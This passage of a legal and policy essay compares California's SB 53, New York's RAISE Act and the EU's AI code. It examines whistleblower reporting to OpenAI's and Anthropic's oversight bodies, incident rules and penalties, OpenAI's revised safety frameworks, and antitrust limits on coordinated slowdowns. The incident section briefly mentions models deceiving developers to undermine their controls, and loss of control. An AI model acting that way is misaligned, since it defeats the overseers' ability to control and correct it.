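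| EU AI Act and its code | Duties since August 2025; the act's timetable starts enforcement in August 2026 | A board committee or other independent body oversees risk | Outside evaluators in many cases, and the EU's AI Office |

New York is already preparing to enforce its law. Its Department of Financial Services opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit a week later. This gives New York a specialized office before California, which sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, an agency that also deals with earthquakes and wildfires.

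#### Reports that can miss the overseers

California requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a similar rule in Illinois and notes that New York has no whistleblower provisions.

At Anthropic, this duty covers the directors whom the Trust elects, but not the trustees. At OpenAI, it covers the company's directors, who include most members of the SSC. But Paul Christiano and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sit only on the nonprofit's board, so the statute does not clearly entitle them to see the reports. OpenAI can share the reports with them anyway, and would have trouble justifying a refusal, given the committee's other rights.

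A similar gap affects employees. SB 53 protects safety staff who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a fellow safety employee who can investigate. It does not mention trustees or a committee of a parent charity. An OpenAI employee could argue that the SSC has authority over everyone at the company. An Anthropic employee who wrote to the trustees would find this harder to argue, because the trustees have no authority over daily management. Other California law may protect these employees, but they should be able to tell whether they are protected before they report a concern.

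#### Incidents and penalties

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both states require developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They use the same narrow definition of an incident. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if it undermines the developer's controls, substantially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

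OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the break-in at Hugging Face fell outside this definition because it injured nobody and the damage was far below the law's billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. The EU's rules fit the case better. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that its model was involved.

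The American penalties are small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. In the earlier example, a two-month delay that protected the public would cost a developer $500 million. Even if California were certain to catch and fine the company, it would take more than 500 violations for the fines to exceed that cost. At New York's higher rate of $3 million, it would take 167. The EU can fine such developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which is $600 million for a company with turnover of $20 billion. The delay would then cost less than the expected fine if the chance of a maximum fine were above five in six.

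One rule in SB 53 bears directly on legitimation. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company told the public that an independent committee reviewed every dangerous model, and the committee had never seen half of them, the attorney general could sue over the claim. The law thus gives outsiders some protection against a company that overstates what its oversight body does, although someone inside would probably have to reveal the truth first.

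#### Europe's rules for an overseer

The EU's code is the only one of these instruments that describes what an internal overseer should look like. It divides responsibility among four roles:

- A board committee, or another suitable independent body such as a council, oversees how the company manages serious risks.
- Senior managers in charge of research or products own the risks that their work creates.
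- An executive who does not run research or products monitors those managers.
- An internal auditor or someone similar tells the overseers whether the system works.

Companies that adopt this arrangement, as appropriate to their risks, count as meeting the code's requirement on responsibility. The code also requires them to give each role enough staff, money, information and computing power. The staffing requirement is directly relevant to the complaint that the SSC has no staff of its own.

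A developer must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model by the time it goes on sale. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and how the company decided to proceed. The office can ask for records of other key decisions. European officials therefore have a way to find out whether a committee argued at length before approving a model.

But all these duties fall on the company. No law discussed here requires an embedded body to report to a regulator, tell the regulator when managers ignore its advice, or even confirm that it saw the evidence. Ayres and Braithwaite thought such a duty essential to enforced self-regulation. Legislators have adopted much of the rest of meta-regulation, but they treat the company as a single unit and leave it to pass information to its own overseers. The RAISE Act gives New York's new office some rulemaking power, which might let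 the office ask for such reports without another statute.

### OpenAI's two safety documents

OpenAI's two safety frameworks suggest that when a law punishes companies for breaking their own promises, they may promise less. The Preparedness Framework dates from 2023 and last changed in April 2025. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it designated as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it needs under the EU's code. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one.

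| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model with critical capabilities | Further development stops | The model is not deployed while the remaining risk is too high |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
| The internal Safety Advisory Group | Decides on threats, thresholds and safeguards | Gives recommendations and can propose changes |
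| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases |

The criticism is mostly fair, but the first row is less clear than Not For Private Gain suggests. The new framework allows development to continue where the remaining risk is acceptable. A reader could infer that development must otherwise stop, although OpenAI states a firm prohibition only for deployment. The last row matters more after the Hugging Face incident, because it involved models not yet available to the public.

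SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework but not for writing a modest one, provided that it covers the ten subjects. Suppose a company intends to hire outside testers for every major model but knows that it might miss one in a busy year. If it promises in its framework to hire them, it risks a fine and a public lawsuit. If it writes that it "may" hire them, it can behave the same way with no legal risk, so a good lawyer will recommend "may".

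The size of the fines makes this worse. A fine of one million dollars is far too small to force an expensive delay, but a finding that OpenAI had violated a safety law would embarrass the company and help anyone who later sued it for damages. The law can therefore lead companies to make more cautious promises without making their conduct much safer.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, critics accused it of violating California's SB 53 because they thought it had not followed its Preparedness Framework. The accusation may have prompted the narrower document, which came out three months later, but the timing does not prove it. Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Two companies with different politics and different oversight bodies responded to the law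 in the same way, so the incentive probably matters more than either company's character.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes the change differently. It calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and says the framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. The new document applies the relevant parts of that framework to specific legal duties. In the new document, OpenAI adds that the older framework defines catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power.

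This account is reasonable but incomplete. Safety researchers need a document they can revise as they learn, and they may write more ambitiously if prosecutors will not treat every sentence as a binding promise. A law that punished companies only for their most ambitious commitments would discourage them from making any. But without legal enforcement, the public has to trust OpenAI to keep the commitments that go beyond the law, as it did before SB 53.

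The two documents may also be less separate than they look. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition whatever OpenAI calls it. The new document refers readers to an appendix of the old one for how the company decides on deployment. California's attorney general could argue that both are enforceable, though no court appears to have considered this. The attorney general could also invoke the ban on misleading statements if OpenAI tells the public that it follows the Preparedness Framework when it does not.

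#### The SSC's place in the new document

The Frontier Governance Framework gives the SSC a very small role. OpenAI's legal department manages updates, and important ones "will be presented" to the committee for oversight. The document does not mention the committee's power to halt a release. For EU purposes, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in Europe, are responsible for overseeing serious risks.

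The Irish arrangement has a legal reason, since European officials would hold the provider responsible. But a subsidiary's directors usually depend on the parent company for their positions. The code would have allowed OpenAI to give the task to an independent body, and OpenAI already had one with more power.

OpenAI could also easily have strengthened the SSC in the United States by writing into its framework that no covered model goes on sale without the committee's approval. Ignoring the committee would then have violated SB 53, and the state could have enforced the SSC's authority under an AI safety law as well as under its agreement with the charity. Anthropic could do something similar by promising that its trustees will see every risk report before release. Any developer can thus use SB 53 to give its embedded body legal backing, but only by writing that body's role into its framework.

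The EU's code is harder for companies to avoid through careful drafting because it sets some of the content of their rules. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable, and to give independent evaluators access after release unless a similar model has already proved safe. OpenAI's phrase "may solicit" does not cancel those commitments. They show the practical value of the minimum standards that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, and of a public authority that can tell when a company's rules fall below them.

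### Why developers cannot simply agree to slow down

Antitrust law limits what overseers can do about competition between developers. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay products is a classic example. A company may slow down on its own, so the SSC can lawfully halt an OpenAI model, and Anthropic's directors can postpone one of theirs. But the two groups would take a serious legal risk if they agreed to wait for each other.

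In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against each other on price, and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that an industry could not replace that decision with its own view of public safety.

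On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

The subscribers will find it hard to make their case if public statements are their main evidence. Companies that say similar things have not necessarily agreed on anything, and under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) a lawsuit that shows only parallel behaviour fails at the start. Companies are also generally immune from antitrust claims for asking the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. But a company that says it will slow down if its rivals do takes more legal risk, because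 a court could read this as an invitation to coordinate. Anthropic's position on pacing the frontier is roughly of this kind, since it would take most steps only with the rest of the industry. There seems to have been no ruling in the case by early December.

Five days after the lawsuit, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He may have wanted credit for the pauses, but "unilaterally" is also the word an antitrust lawyer would want him to use. In the same speech he asked for national and international standards on testing, risk assessment and human oversight, a kind of request the law protects.

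Antitrust law therefore gives cautious developers a reason to seek regulation. Agreeing with each other to wait is legally risky, but they can ask a legislature to require everyone to wait, and complying with a valid federal statute is lawful. An embedded body that worries about a race has the same reason to want a statute.

Antitrust law may also push voluntary agreements towards procedure. Six companies can agree to set up board committees and hire auditors with little antitrust risk, because neither step restricts what they sell. An agreement to limit the speed of training would carry far more legal risk, even if the White House encouraged it, because informal approval from officials does not create immunity. An industry that wanted to act together on safety would therefore find committees the easiest thing to offer, whether or not they were the right response to the danger.

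An exemption could change this, but companies legally allowed to discuss release dates could also use those discussions to protect their profits, and outsiders would struggle to tell a delay for safety from one that kept prices high. Guidance from regulators on sharing test results and reports of dangerous behaviour would be a smaller step, since companies can share these without agreeing on when to release a model.
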